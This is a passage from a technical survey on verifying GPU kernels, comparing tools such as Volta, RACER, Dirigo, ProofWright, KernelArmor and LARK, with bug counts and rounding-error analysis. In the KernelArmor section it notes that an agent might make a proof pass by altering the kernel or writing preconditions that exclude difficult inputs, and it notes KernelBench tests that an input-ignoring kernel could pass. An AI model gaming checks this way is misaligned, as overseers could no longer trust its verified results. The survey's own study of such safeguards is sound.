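Better solvers can make this verdict rarer, but no general checker can avoid it. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether a formula is zero everywhere if the formula may combine $x$, rational numbers, $\pi$ and $\log 2$ using addition, multiplication, exponentials, sines and absolute values. A checker can avoid this limit only by accepting fewer formulas, as Volta does.

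Vu and Tan found 82 bugs, 35 of them through race or memory alarms. That left 47 for the comparison of formulas. Simplification alone exposed only one of these, where the difference was a nonzero constant. The fallback methods exposed 40 more, 36 by substituting exact numbers and four with Z3. RACER returned Unknown for the last six, which the researchers found by reading the kernel code alongside the formulas that RACER could not resolve.

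Dirigo requires stronger evidence before reporting a wrong result. It uses the solver to search for an input that makes the difference large, then runs both original programs on that input to check whether the difference appears. For 221 programs, the solver found the formulas unequal but Dirigo could not confirm the difference this way. Some of these may be real bugs for which the search found no confirming input, and others may come from errors in Dirigo's model, so Biberstein and colleagues did not count any as bugs.

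## How many real CUDA and Triton kernels can be checked today

The share of kernels that a checker can handle depends on how the kernels were chosen. Driscoll and colleagues tested Volta on a few dozen kernels, many of them well known, and report that it gave a correct verdict on every one. Vu and Tan collected 2,408 kernels from deployed libraries. RACER proved 1,698 of them equivalent to a reference in at least one launch configuration and found no sign of a bug in those kernels' other configurations. Biberstein and colleagues ran Dirigo on 6,988 programs written by language models, and it proved 1,646 of them correct at every output cell.

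### Well-known kernels, one thread block each

Driscoll and colleagues tested Volta on kernels written by programmers, language models and a compiler. Each test compares the first thread block of an optimized kernel with the first block of a simpler reference. The times below include symbolic execution and the comparison of formulas.

| Kernels | Work of the first block | Optimized kernels proved | Time per kernel |
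|---|---|---|---|
| Array sums from NVIDIA's tutorial | Add 128 numbers | 3 | under 0.01 seconds |
| Matrix products from a tutorial by Simon Boehm | 64 × 64 tile of a 4096 × 4096 result | 6 | about 2 minutes |
| FlashAttention, versions 1 and 2 | One attention head, 16 queries and 512 keys | 3 | about 2.7 minutes |
| Causal attention | Same, with later tokens masked | 4 | 4 to 12 seconds |
| Convolution by a language model | 128 × 128 tile | 1 | 46 seconds |
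| Matrix products by Claude Code | 32 × 32 tile | 3 | 42 to 53 seconds |
| Matrix products by the compiler TileLang | Tiles of up to 64 × 32 | 3 | 4 to 79 seconds |

Some of these kernels are close to what companies run in production. Boehm's kernel goes from 1 percent of the speed of NVIDIA's matrix library in its first version to 95 percent in its last. After 13 rounds of optimization by a language model, the convolution kernel runs 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. It has 1,312 lines of PTX, compared with 463 for the reference. The threads of its first block execute about 102,000 warp-level synchronization instructions, while the reference has none.

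Verification time depends mostly on how much the two kernels' formulas differ. For FlashAttention, Volta spends about 154 seconds proving the two forms of softmax equivalent and only 4 to 8 seconds running the kernels symbolically. The causal kernels take much less time because both versions use the same softmax and differ only in how they skip the masked positions. Their formulas are identical after symbolic execution, so these four proofs test that step but hardly test the algebra. The proofs for the TileLang kernels, which multiply float16 matrices, don't cover rounding.

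This evaluation shows that Volta can handle several important kernels, but not what share of all kernels it can handle. That share looks much smaller outside the selection. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that only about 242 of their 6,988 programs would suit Volta, even if it were extended to compare a kernel with a single PyTorch operator. In the other programs, the language model did not simply replace each operator with its own kernel, and a kernel that fuses several operators has no matching reference block. They did not run Volta, which they describe as not open source, although the August 2026 version of the Volta paper links to its code.

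### Kernels from deployed libraries

Vu and Tan gathered their kernels from 41 open-source repositories, ran each one on a GPU and recorded its launch configuration. They compared some kernels with an independent implementation from another library. For the others, they either had a language-model agent draft a naive reference under their direction or compared the kernel with itself in a second configuration that should give the same result. Comparing a kernel with itself is the weakest check because it misses any mistake that affects both configurations equally.

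| Result across all of a kernel's configurations | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one proof and no sign of a bug | 1,698 | 70.5% |
| Bug candidate | 197 | 8.2% |
| Only timeouts | 14 | 0.6% |
| RACER refused to execute the kernel | 499 | 20.7% |

A kernel counts as a bug candidate if any configuration produced a witness, an Unknown verdict, or a race or memory alarm, even if RACER proved it equivalent in another. RACER produced witnesses for 77 kernels, Unknown verdicts for 23 and alarms for 110, with some overlap. Timeouts were more common than the table shows. RACER timed out at least once on 146 kernels, but it reached a proof or a refutation for 132 of them in another configuration.

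RACER proved 1,698 (89 percent) of the 1,909 kernels it could execute. The main obstacle for this collection is therefore modelling what GPU instructions do, and the algebra of the formulas is a smaller one.

The 82 bugs in 23 libraries came from these candidates. Dividing 82 by 197 does not give the true-alarm rate, because several kernels can share a bug, and Vu and Tan excluded duplicates and new findings they had not reported to the developers. Six of the bugs were already known. The other 76 now have a bug report or a proposed fix with the libraries, and 41 of these count as confirmed. Developers have fixed 29 and acknowledged four, and independent contributors have validated eight.

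Maintainers have confirmed all 11 new bugs in flash-linear-attention and all 6 in attorch, but only 5 of the 23 in FlagGems, the library with the most bugs. They may not have looked at the other reports yet. So far, only Vu and Tan have judged 35 of the 76 new bugs to be real.

At least 49 of the 82 bugs are in libraries built around Triton: FlagGems, flash-linear-attention, attorch, Triton-distributed and Liger-Kernel.

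### Why tests had missed the 82 bugs

Vu and Tan assigned each bug to the main reason that a test can overlook it.

Seven bugs appear only with input values that random tests rarely produce. attorch's hardshrink, which replaces small inputs with 0, is wrong only when an input exactly equals the threshold. Other bugs in this group involve special labels that mark elements for the kernel to ignore.

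Eleven depend on something the tests never vary, such as the previous contents of memory, the layout of a tensor or a parameter setting. One of them is the Triton-distributed reduction that adds its result to an uninitialized cell.

In six cases the kernel computes the right output but also writes outside it. For example, a flash-linear-attention kernel for the gradient of squared ReLU handles 4,096 elements per block and always writes 4,096 results. If the output has 64 elements, those 64 are correct, but the other 4,032 results overwrite the memory after them. A test that compares only the output tensor still passes.

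Six produce an error smaller than the test's tolerance, among them a FlagGems normalization kernel with a wrong sign.

Forty of the remaining 52 would show up if somebody compared the kernel with an independent reference in the right configuration, but the existing tests skip the faulty path, repeat the same mistake or don't compare the result. One FlagGems kernel, for example, normalizes along the last axis even when the caller asks for a different one. An attention kernel in attorch maps every head to head 0, so all heads return the same output. The other 12 are seven out-of-bounds reads, four data races and one change to padding that should stay the same.

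Vu and Tan then asked how many of the 82 bugs other methods would find.

| Why tests miss the bug | Bugs | Ideal differential tester | Compute Sanitizer | Volta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare input value | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory, layout or settings that tests don't vary | 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Writes outside the output | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Error below the tolerance | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 52 | 40 | 11 | 6 |
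| Total | 82 | 47 | 18 | 9 |

The three totals come from different kinds of evidence. The ideal differential tester is hypothetical. Vu and Tan assumed it had an independent reference, knew which configuration triggers the bug and could try every possible input tensor, then judged bug by bug whether it would notice a difference above the tolerance. Real tests are much weaker. However, a developer could fill memory with garbage before a run or inspect the memory around the output, and Vu and Tan acknowledge that some kinds of concrete tests might expose the other 35 bugs too.

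In recorded runs, NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer made 18 detections, seven of which were reads past the end of a buffer. It reported none of the four data races, though it might report them in other configurations or on other runs.

Vu and Tan ran the published version of Volta, which had 73 misses. In 41 of them, it stopped at an instruction it does not support. Three comparisons failed because the two kernels divide the output differently among their blocks, and four needed several kernel launches. At least 25 of the misses have no stated cause.

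The comparison favors RACER because it includes only bugs that RACER helped to find. It shows that existing tools miss many of these bugs, but it can't reveal bugs that the other tools would catch and RACER would miss. A fair ranking would need bugs from an independent source.

### Programs that language models wrote

KernelBench is a benchmark in which a language model must rewrite PyTorch code as a faster program that computes the same thing. Its first level has single operators, and its second has 100 tasks that each combine several. In 2025, Sakana AI published a large archive of solutions by its language-model agents. Biberstein and colleagues took from it the 6,988 second-level solutions that KernelBench's differential test had marked correct. Most contain one custom CUDA kernel and about 100 lines of code. They gave Dirigo two minutes per program for symbolic execution and four minutes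 for checking output cells.

| Result | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bug found | 600 | 8.6% |
| Correct at every cell checked, at least five | 3,341 | 47.8% |
| Out of time | 1,175 | 16.8% |
| Unsupported | 1,872 | 26.8% |

The 1,646 complete proofs come from a separate, longer run, in which Dirigo checked every output cell of the programs it was expected to finish within an hour on 40 processor threads. This run also used the option that treats the approximate form of GELU as equal to the exact one, so even these proofs rely on that assumption.

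The share of buggy programs rises to 15 percent counting only the 3,941 on which Dirigo reached a verdict. But many solutions in the archive are near-copies of one another, so one mistake can count many times. The 600 buggy programs cover 68 of the 100 tasks, and one group of 135 programs that drop, add or reorder an operation comes from only three tasks.

| Kind of bug | Programs | Also reported by Compute Sanitizer |
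|---|---|---|
| Missing or misplaced synchronization | 220 | 220 |
| Faulty exchange of values within a warp | 73 | 14 |
| Invalid or uninitialized memory access | 81 | 58 |
| Wrong computation | 226 | 3 |

Dirigo found the 374 bugs in the first three rows during symbolic execution, before it compared any formulas. These programs break the rules of CUDA, but some may return correct results on current GPUs. For example, 80 rely on the threads of a warp moving in lockstep, an outdated assumption that Volta also found in NVIDIA's old tutorial. Another 67 declare that a whole warp takes part in an exchange when some of its threads have skipped that code. The 226 programs in the last row do return wrong results. Biberstein and colleagues ran each one on an input for which its output differs from the reference by much more than the tolerance.

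Compute Sanitizer reported all 220 synchronization errors here but none of the four races in the comparison by Vu and Tan. How much it catches evidently depends on the kernels and the runs. It is almost useless for finding wrong computations, since a program can access memory correctly and still add up the wrong numbers.

Of the bugs Dirigo found, it reported 93 percent within a minute and 97 percent within two. Most of that time went into recording which operators and kernels the program runs. The search took a median of 1.9 seconds.

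### A loop that stops one step early

The kernel that adds up 32 minimums instead of 64 is one of the 226, and random tests could not catch its fault. Biberstein and colleagues trace the fault to the condition of one loop. Each block has 256 threads, which place their values in shared memory. The loop then repeatedly folds the upper half of the values onto the lower half, from 256 values to 128 and then to 64. It stops there, but it should fold once more, to 32, because the last step adds up only 32 values, by direct exchange within a warp. As a result, half of the tensor's rows never enter the sum.

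KernelBench draws the program's inputs at random. After the first operation, a convolution, the values are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The kernel takes the smallest of 16 of these values, which usually lies between −0.4 and −0.1. Adding 32 of these minimums gives a sum between about −10 and −4, and adding all 64 gives a lower one. GELU turns both sums into almost exactly 0.

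A difference above KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 would require the sum of 32 minimums to exceed about −2.7, which is an average above −0.08. Their typical average is around −0.2. The sum never rose above −3.7 in the 400,000 cells that Biberstein and colleagues simulated. More random tests of the same kind would therefore be unlikely to find such a difference.

Other KernelBench tasks have the same weakness in simpler forms. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the examples mean(softmax(x)) and relu(x − 2). Softmax outputs always sum to 1, so their mean depends only on how many there are, and relu(x − 2) returns 0 for every input below 2. A kernel that ignores its input could pass such a test. The paper also describes a kernel that misused its threads and still passed, and it criticizes KernelBench for not varying tensor shapes and memory layouts.

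The benchmark's developers have addressed some of these problems. Stanford's *KernelBench v0.1* can draw random inputs from distributions other than the normal one, though somebody still has to guess which distribution would expose a given bug. According to Turing, an AI company with its own kernel benchmark, Meta's KernelBench-Verified adds a baseline in TF32, a shorter number format that GPUs can use for multiplying float32 matrices. This makes it harder for a kernel to look fast only because it computes with fewer digits, but it wouldn't make the loop bug easier to find.

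### Comparing PyTorch with Triton

Gimlet Labs, a company that works on AI performance, has a checker that compares programs before they reach PTX. Taneja, St. John and Serrino (2026), in *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker*, presented it as early work at a workshop on array programming. One program can be PyTorch code and the other a Triton kernel, or both can be of the same kind. The checker works in five steps:

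1. It extracts the graph of operators from the PyTorch code.
2. It expands the Triton kernel's intermediate code, which still describes operations on whole tiles of data.
3. It breaks compound operations into basic ones.
4. It reduces operations on tensors to formulas for single numbers.
5. It asks Z3 whether any input makes the two formulas differ.

Working at this level avoids threads, barriers and addresses in PTX, which take up most of the effort in Volta, RACER and Dirigo. But such a check would miss any mistake the Triton compiler makes when generating PTX.

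The checker proved that 16 optimized kernels from KernelBench's 100-task first level are equivalent to their baselines. It handles straight-line kernels without loops, which Taneja and colleagues say are common in language model output. It also confirmed two bugs in kernels that had passed numerical tests.

In one of the two, the program had truncated a constant to fit float32, and the resulting error was about a hundred times smaller than a typical tolerance. It is debatable whether this is a bug, because nearly every constant in a float32 program is rounded. A checker that works with exact numbers can't distinguish a rounded constant from a wrong one, since both differ from the reference, so a person has to decide which differences matter.

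### What remains out of reach

Kernels whose branches or memory addresses depend on tensor values, such as those that select the $k$ largest values, are the hardest to support. Volta, RACER and Dirigo all reject them. This barely lowers Dirigo's figures, because none of the reference programs in KernelBench's first three levels has such branches.

Adding support for missing instructions is mainly a matter of engineering. Volta lacks the asynchronous copies that recent attention kernels use, and Dirigo's prototype lacks an instruction that lets the threads of a warp vote on a condition. RACER covers more, but it still rejects some integer operations and synchronization patterns. Vu and Tan do not say how many of its 499 rejections come from missing instructions and how many from data-dependent branches, so it is unclear how far supporting more instructions would raise the 70 percent.

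A proof also applies only to the shapes that were checked. The squared-ReLU kernel writes past its output only if the output's length is not a multiple of 4,096, so RACER could prove it correct at length 4,096 and would raise an alarm at length 64. A proof for one configuration covers every value in the tensors, but the configurations someone chooses to check are still a sample, much like the inputs of a differential test. The 1,698 proved kernels may therefore contain bugs that appear only at other sizes.

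The last limit is time, which grows with tensor size. RACER's mean time rose from 5.5 to 14.3 seconds when Vu and Tan doubled one dimension of 38 kernels, and to 30.3 seconds when they quadrupled it. Tensors of production size could take far longer. Volta avoids the extra time by checking a single block. At about two minutes per block, checking all 4,096 blocks of Boehm's matrix product would take Volta nearly six days on one processor core, or a little over an hour on 128 cores if there were enough memory.

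## Proofs about CUDA kernels written with the help of language models

Volta and RACER need little help from the programmer, but each of their proofs covers only the tensor shapes and thread counts of one launch. Deductive verification, an older method, can cover every size at once if somebody writes down, in a form that a program can check, why the code is correct.

### Contracts, loop invariants and permissions

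To use a deductive verifier, a programmer adds logical statements, called annotations, to the code. A function's contract consists of a precondition, which must be true when the function starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it returns. A loop invariant is a statement that remains true each time a loop repeats. Without running the code, the verifier tries to prove that the function meets its contract on every input that satisfies the precondition.

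Suppose a loop computes one element of a matrix product by adding $a_k b_k$ to a variable $s$ for $k = 0, \dots, N-1$. Over the reals, a suitable invariant is

$$0 \le k \le N \quad\text{and}\quad s = \sum_{j<k} a_j b_j.$$

This is true at the start, when $k = 0$ and $s = 0$. If it is true for some $k < N$, the loop adds $a_k b_k$ to $s$, which makes it true for $k+1$. The loop ends at $k = N$, so $s$ is then the sum of all the products. The argument works for any $N$.

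VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs from the University of Twente, adds permissions to these statements. Every memory cell has a total permission of 1. A thread needs all of it to write the cell and any fraction of it to read, so no thread can write a cell that another thread may access. For the vector addition, the contract gives every thread a fraction of the permission for each input cell, and it gives thread $t$ of block $b$ full permission for output element $t + b \cdot T$, if that element exists. VerCors must show that no two threads receive the same element, which follows from $t < T$. If the kernel lacks the comparison with the vector's length, the last threads write to cells they have no permission for, and the proof fails.

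Threads exchange permissions at barriers. In the four-thread softmax, thread $t$ starts with the whole permission for `buf[t]`. Under the barrier's annotation, each thread gives up that permission and receives a quarter of the permission for each of the four cells, which is enough to read them. Without the barrier, thread 0 gets no permission for `buf[1]`, so VerCors rejects the read.

VerCors turns the code and its annotations into formulas for the solver Z3. With a strong enough postcondition, it can also prove that a kernel computes the right values. In 2022, Mohsen Safari and Marieke Huisman used it to verify two standard parallel algorithms in CUDA, prefix sum and stream compaction.

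### ProofWright

Few people wrote such proofs for GPU kernels because they take so much work. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) shows a plain matrix-product kernel whose annotations include permissions for three arrays, a loop invariant, a helper function for memory addresses and three assertions about that function. The annotations serve only to prove that the kernel is safe. Each new version of a kernel may need new annotations, and language models now produce new versions faster than experts can annotate them.

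A language model can also write the annotations. The verifier checks them, so a wrong invariant makes the proof fail rather than producing a false result. An overly strong precondition is more dangerous, because if a contract requires something impossible, no real launch satisfies it and VerCors can prove anything about the kernel. ProofWright prompts the model for the weakest precondition that makes the kernel safe. The researchers ran basic checks that the contracts were not trivially impossible to satisfy, but did not confirm that the preconditions were the weakest.

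Models had seen little VerCors code in training, so Chatterjee and colleagues at NVIDIA, Georgia Tech and Stanford gave their agent two documents to work from. One is a fixed collection of syntax rules, ten annotated kernels and typical errors with their repairs. The other is a guide that the model writes and extends after successful proofs. In the guide, the model came to distinguish families of kernels, such as elementwise operations and reductions, that need different permission patterns. Without the guide, the agent proved none of the test kernels safe, and adding the ten examples directly to the prompt raised the number only to 13.

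With both documents, ProofWright proved that 74 of 100 kernels, written by Claude Sonnet 4 for KernelBench's first level, were free of data races and illegal memory accesses. A failed proof is weak evidence of a bug. In 17 of the other cases, the annotations looked reasonable but the solver failed, often because of small details. One correct loop added up several products per iteration, and VerCors could verify it only after the researchers deleted the last two products or restricted by hand which facts the solver could use. In the remaining nine, the agent never found the right permissions or VerCors lacked a feature.

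A proof over all launches can find races that testing misses. For example, one generated sigmoid kernel processes elements in groups of four, and then the first thread of each block processes the leftover elements (at most three). Several blocks can write the same leftover element. In the code as printed, this race can happen only when blocks have one or two threads, because with larger blocks every block after the first starts past the end of the vector. The kernel passed repeated unit tests, and Chatterjee and colleagues could not expose the race with NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer.

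ProofWright also tries to prove that a kernel computes the right function. An ordinary program translates the PyTorch code into a definition in the proof assistant Rocq. The model then writes its own definition of what the kernel computes and proves in Rocq that the two definitions agree. Finally, the model turns its definition into postconditions, which VerCors checks against the CUDA code.

This worked for 14 of the 100 kernels. In each of those 14, which include activation functions, a single thread computes each output element. For three loss functions, ProofWright proved the elementwise kernel but not the reduction kernel that adds up its results. A reduction needs invariants about what all threads have contributed so far, which ProofWright's method for producing postconditions could not express.

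The step from Rocq to VerCors is the weakest part of the method, because a language model performs it and no proof covers it. Chatterjee and colleagues checked the 14 results by hand, but their printed ReLU example shows what could go wrong. The Rocq definition is $(x + |x|)/2$, which equals ReLU, while both the kernel and its postcondition use $x + |x|/2$, which gives 3 instead of 2 for $x = 2$. The listing is probably just missing parentheses, but VerCors would accept the printed kernel because its postcondition contains the same mistake.

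### KernelArmor

VerCors did not model many instructions that fast kernels use. *KernelArmor*, a November 2026 follow-up by NVIDIA researchers, extended VerCors with asynchronous copies, warp barriers, accesses to several packed numbers at once, and contracts for tensor-core operations and library calls. The extended verifier withholds permission for the destination of an asynchronous copy until the matching wait, so the proof fails if a thread reads the destination too early.

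The agent must not make a proof succeed by changing the kernel. After the model adds its annotations, an ordinary program removes them and compares the remaining code byte for byte with the version the model received. Any difference stops the process. This check does not cover the contract, so the model may still write a precondition that excludes difficult inputs. "Verified" therefore means safe under the stated preconditions and, for library calls, assuming the library is correct.

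The researchers ran KernelArmor with GPT-6 Astra on 740 implementations that contain 1,370 kernels:

| Source | Implementations | Proved safe | Potential bug | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOL-ExecBench (production and newer AI workloads) | 64 | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Optimized CUDA suite | 28 | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| KernelBench solutions | 648 | 48 | 540 | 60 |
| Total | 740 | 84 (11.4%) | 582 (78.6%) | 74 (10.0%) |

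The potential bugs are less alarming than one might think from their number. In 311 of the 582 cases the main finding is an integer overflow, and in 175 it is a misaligned memory access. One pooling kernel, for example, computes $bC + c$ in 32-bit arithmetic from the image index $b$, the channel index $c$ and the number of channels $C$. This overflows at $b = 65{,}536$ and $C = 32{,}768$, but a float32 tensor of that size would need more than 8 gigabytes. Such a kernel accepts inputs it can't handle, which matters only if someone supplies them.

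Other findings need only small inputs. One kernel reads gradients from a cache at positions listed in a tensor, then sets each entry it has read to zero. If a position appears twice, two blocks can use the same entry, and one may read the zero that the other wrote. The addresses depend on tensor values, so Volta, RACER and Dirigo would not analyse the kernel.

On the 100 kernels from the ProofWright study, KernelArmor proved 89 safe, reported ten potential overflows and left one undecided. The new verifier may not account for all of the improvement from 74 to 89, because the agent also used a model that came out after ProofWright.

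KernelArmor also worked as a filter while a model optimized kernels. Claude Opus 4.8 made seven separate attempts at each of 11 tasks, with eight rounds per attempt. With the filter, the agent could keep a new best kernel only if KernelArmor proved it safe. Without it, the agent kept the fastest kernel that passed the tests. All 77 attempts with the filter ended with a verified kernel, and their average speedup was 99 percent of that achieved without it. Only 12 of the 77 final kernels produced without the filter could be verified.

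In early runs, the agent stopped using NVIDIA's matrix library, though nobody had asked it to, because it assumed that the verifier could not handle library calls. Its speedup fell from about 20 times to about 2.5 times. Adding a sentence to the prompt to explain that the verifier supports these calls restored the speed. The median verification run took 12 minutes, and a typical attempt spent nearly an hour and a half on proofs.

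*Ave* (Mai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives agents feedback that takes less work to produce than a proof of the whole kernel. In its programming language for kernels, the compiler attaches a symbolic label to each tensor element, such as its attention head and its position along the summed axis, and follows these labels through shared memory and changes of layout. An assertion can then require that the two elements in each multiplication have matching labels. If an SMT solver finds a possible mismatch, the compiler reports the thread, the element and the place in the code. The check adds nothing to the kernel's running time. The analysis merges different paths through the program, so a reported mismatch may not occur in practice.

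This feedback helped GPT-5.6 Sol write kernels for an AMD GPU that reached 89 to 99 percent of the throughput of expert libraries. The assertions cover only the relationships that someone stated, and Mai and colleagues state that full correctness is out of scope.

### Equivalence over Float32

KernelArmor proves nothing about the numbers a kernel computes, and ProofWright's definitions mostly use integers or reals. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) aims to prove that a kernel and its PyTorch specification return the same float32 values. It uses Lean, a proof assistant similar to Rocq.

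Lean has fast built-in floating-point numbers, but they run as compiled code that its proof checker cannot examine. *TorchLean* (2026), by George, Cruden and colleagues, describes a Lean library of neural-network operations that offers two other definitions of float32 under one name. One reproduces IEEE 754 bit by bit, including infinities and NaN. The other treats each finite result as a rounded real number, which is more convenient for theorems about error. Browne and colleagues also point to FloatSpec, fp-lean and FLoPS, which formalize floating-point arithmetic in Lean. FLoPS covers the number formats of P3109, a draft IEEE standard for machine learning.

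Their pipeline works as follows:

1. An ordinary program reads the PyTorch code as a computation graph and translates it into TorchLean, with a proof that the graph matches one of 30 prepared specifications.
2. A language model writes a CUDA kernel with VerCors annotations.
3. A second ordinary program translates the kernel into a sequential program in Velvet, a Lean library for contracts and loop invariants, and attaches the specification as the postcondition.
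4. The SMT solver cvc5 tries to prove the result, and the pipeline trusts its verdict. If cvc5 fails, another agent can write a Lean proof or add helpful lemmas.
5. VerCors checks the CUDA kernel for memory errors and data races.

The sequential program in step 3 represents the kernel faithfully only if the kernel has no data races, so the equivalence proof also depends on step 5. If either proof fails, the model gets the error messages and starts another round, up to five rounds per problem.

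Browne and colleagues tried GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 on 30 KernelBench problems that their translators could handle. The table shows the number of problems on which each proof succeeded in at least one round. "Both" means that one kernel passed both proofs in the same round.

| Kind of problem | Problems | GPT: Lean | GPT: VerCors | GPT: both | Opus: Lean | Opus: VerCors | Opus: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
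| Elementwise | 11 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Matrix product | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Matrix product with further steps | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Reduction | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 18 | 23 | 11 | 30 | 23 | 22 |

Claude Opus 5 proved equivalence on all 30 problems, but VerCors proved its kernels safe on only 23. On one of those 23, Claude never got both proofs in the same round. The seven problems without a safety proof all involve matrix products. Browne and colleagues write that both models passed the safety check on the same 23 problems, but this can't be right because the two models' counts differ in three of the four families.

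The kernels without safety proofs may still be safe. For one matrix product, VerCors rejected a kernel whose memory accesses were all valid. In the next round, the model left the code unchanged and added only the array sizes, which VerCors could not infer.

The 30 out of 30 result is also limited, because the researchers chose problems their translators could handle, ran each model only once, and did not ask for fast kernels.

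### An exponential that nobody defines

CUDA's `expf` has no bit-exact model in Lean, so Browne and colleagues treat it as an unknown function $f$ that the specification and the kernel share. The sigmoid kernel and its specification both compute $1/(1 + f(-x))$ with the same float32 operations, so they agree whatever $f$ is.

The theorem applies to a real GPU only if PyTorch and the kernel use the same implementation of the exponential. This holds if both run on one device and call the same library routine, but it can fail if PyTorch runs on a CPU and the kernel on a GPU. The method also detects when a kernel calls a different function. For one activation, GPT-5.6 Terra used `__expf`, a faster, less accurate version of `expf`. The pipeline gives `__expf` its own symbol, so the proof failed and the model went back to `expf`.

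The pipeline treats the exponential as an unknown function $f$ with no algebraic rules, so it cannot replace $f(a)\,f(b)$ with $f(a+b)$. This rule is false in general for rounded exponentials, but Volta's proof that FlashAttention's softmax equals the textbook formula depends on it.

### Negative zero and NaN

Floating-point arithmetic has two zeros, $+0$ and $-0$, which compare as equal. For a fused matrix product, Claude Opus 5 wrote ReLU as "if $y < 0$, return 0, otherwise return $y$". This is correct over the reals, but the comparison is false when $y$ is $-0$, so the kernel returns $-0$ while the specification returns $+0$. The pipeline rejected the kernel because of this one input value.

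The model next tried "if $y \le 0$, return 0, otherwise return $y$", which agrees with the specification on every input. The earlier rejection reflected a real difference in bits, but the pipeline rejected this version only because the automation could not connect the expression to the maximum in the specification. The pipeline finally accepted a longer version that returns positive numbers and NaN unchanged and $+0$ for everything else.

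GPT-5.6 Terra failed on softmax in all five rounds because it computed the largest input with CUDA's `fmaxf`. This function ignores NaN if its other argument is a number, whereas the maximum in the specification returns NaN. Browne and colleagues conclude that the two kernels disagree on any row that contains a NaN, but the final outputs should still agree. The NaN input is still NaN after the kernel subtracts the maximum and takes the exponential, so the sum of the exponentials is NaN too. Dividing by that sum makes every output in the row NaN, as in the specification. The prover can't use this argument because it has no facts about $f$, not even that $f$ of NaN is NaN.

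The same function would be harmful in ReLU because `fmaxf(y, 0)` turns NaN into 0, and a computation that has already failed would continue with a plausible number.

### Proofs over exact numbers

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) also proves in Lean that a kernel matches its PyTorch reference, but it models floating-point numbers as exact reals. The system reads PTX, CUDA or AMD's similar language HIP. Lean first checks that no two threads conflict between barriers, so the proof can treat threads as if they ran one after another. An agent then groups the kernel's thousands of steps into loops, and Lean proves that the grouped version does the same thing. Finally, agents prove that the grouped version matches the reference.

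With enough tokens, this works on kernels that companies use. Zhang and colleagues took ten kernels from five open-source projects, including the serving systems vLLM and SGLang, and completed proofs for nine. One of the nine is a FlashAttention kernel. They adapted the kernels first, and nine of the ten adapted versions differ slightly in meaning from the originals, for instance by reading a 64-bit index as 32 bits. Each proof used between about 60 million and 530 million input tokens.

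The tenth kernel, a softmax from the project llm.c, has a data race. One thread reads an output cell while another writes it, but the kernel discards the value it read, so no test of its output would show the race. The system also rejected all 42 faulty versions made by changing one detail of a correct kernel, such as a loop bound or a barrier. These kernels covered only ReLU, softmax and matrix multiplication.

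### What each kind of arithmetic hides or rejects

Driscoll and colleagues defend Volta's use of real numbers, arguing that a sound floating-point check would reject many good optimizations. Browne and colleagues reply that real numbers hide differences in how programs behave. Both claims are true, and the results so far show where each one matters.

Volta's side is right about kernels that add up many numbers. In the Float32 pipeline, the specification fixes the order of a sum, and each proved matrix product follows the specification's simple loop. A kernel that added the same products in a tree would usually return slightly different bits, so it could not be proved equivalent to the specification. PyTorch normally leaves matrix products on NVIDIA GPUs to a library that chooses its own order, so a kernel can match the Lean specification bit for bit and still differ from PyTorch's output.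 FlashAttention's softmax could not be proved in this pipeline either, but Zhang and colleagues proved such a kernel using exact arithmetic.

Browne and colleagues are right that a kernel can be proved correct over the reals and still contain a serious numerical mistake. For example, such a proof would allow replacing FlashAttention's softmax with the textbook formula, which returns NaN once inputs get large. ProofWright's ReLU formula $(x + |x|)/2$ has a milder version of the problem. In float32, $x + |x|$ overflows to infinity when $x$ is above about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, though ReLU should return $x$.

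Their own experiment provides less support, because the differences it exposed were small. The rejections they describe in detail concern the sign of a zero, the handling of NaN and a slightly less accurate exponential, and they attribute GPT-5.6 Terra's elementwise failures mainly to kernels that were close to the specification but not bit-identical. A check over the reals would probably have accepted most of these kernels, and few users would notice the differences on ordinary inputs. RACER found much larger bugs in deployed libraries, such as rotating the wrong pairs of numbers, and a check over the reals can detect them. But RACER models arithmetic as exact, so its results can't show how common serious rounding errors are.

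The Float32 proofs also do not guarantee the exact bits that the GPU produces. The translation starts from CUDA source code, and NVIDIA's compiler may by default replace a multiplication and an addition with a fused multiply-add. If the Lean model keeps them separate, the results can differ in the last digit.

For elementwise kernels, bit-exact proof looks like the better choice, since there is no sum to reorder and Claude Opus 5 completed all 11 such proofs. For sums, matrix products and attention, requiring bit-exact proof would rule out the kernels that developers most want to use, so a proof over the reals with an error bound is better. Zhang and colleagues do not prove such a bound. Instead, they compare the kernel with PyTorch on a GPU, within a tolerance reported beside the theorem.

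## Bounding rounding error without running the code

A proof over the reals applies to a kernel's actual outputs only when combined with a bound on rounding error. For sums and matrix products, a few lines of algebra give such a bound. For other formulas, researchers have built tools that derive a bound from the formula without running it on sample inputs.

### A dot product by hand

The algebra starts from the rule for a single rounded operation, $\mathrm{fl}(a \circ b) = (a \circ b)(1 + \delta)$ with $|\delta| \le u$, which numerical analysts call the standard model. Each operation has its own $\delta$, but the bounds below use only the limit $u$ on its size. They also assume that no result overflows or underflows.

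Suppose a loop computes $s = x_1y_1 + \dots + x_ny_n$ by adding one product after another. The first product goes through one rounded multiplication and $n-1$ rounded additions, so it ends up in the result as

$$x_1y_1(1+\delta_1)(1+\delta_2)\cdots(1+\delta_n).$$

No other product picks up more than $n$ factors. Multiplied together, $n$ factors give at most $(1+u)^n \le e^{nu} \le 1/(1-nu)$, where the last step needs $nu < 1$. They therefore differ from 1 by at most

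$$\gamma_n = \frac{1}{1-nu} - 1 = \frac{nu}{1-nu}.$$

(On the low side, $(1-u)^n \ge 1 - nu$, which is closer to 1.) Adding up the errors of all the products gives the bound for the computed sum $\hat s$:

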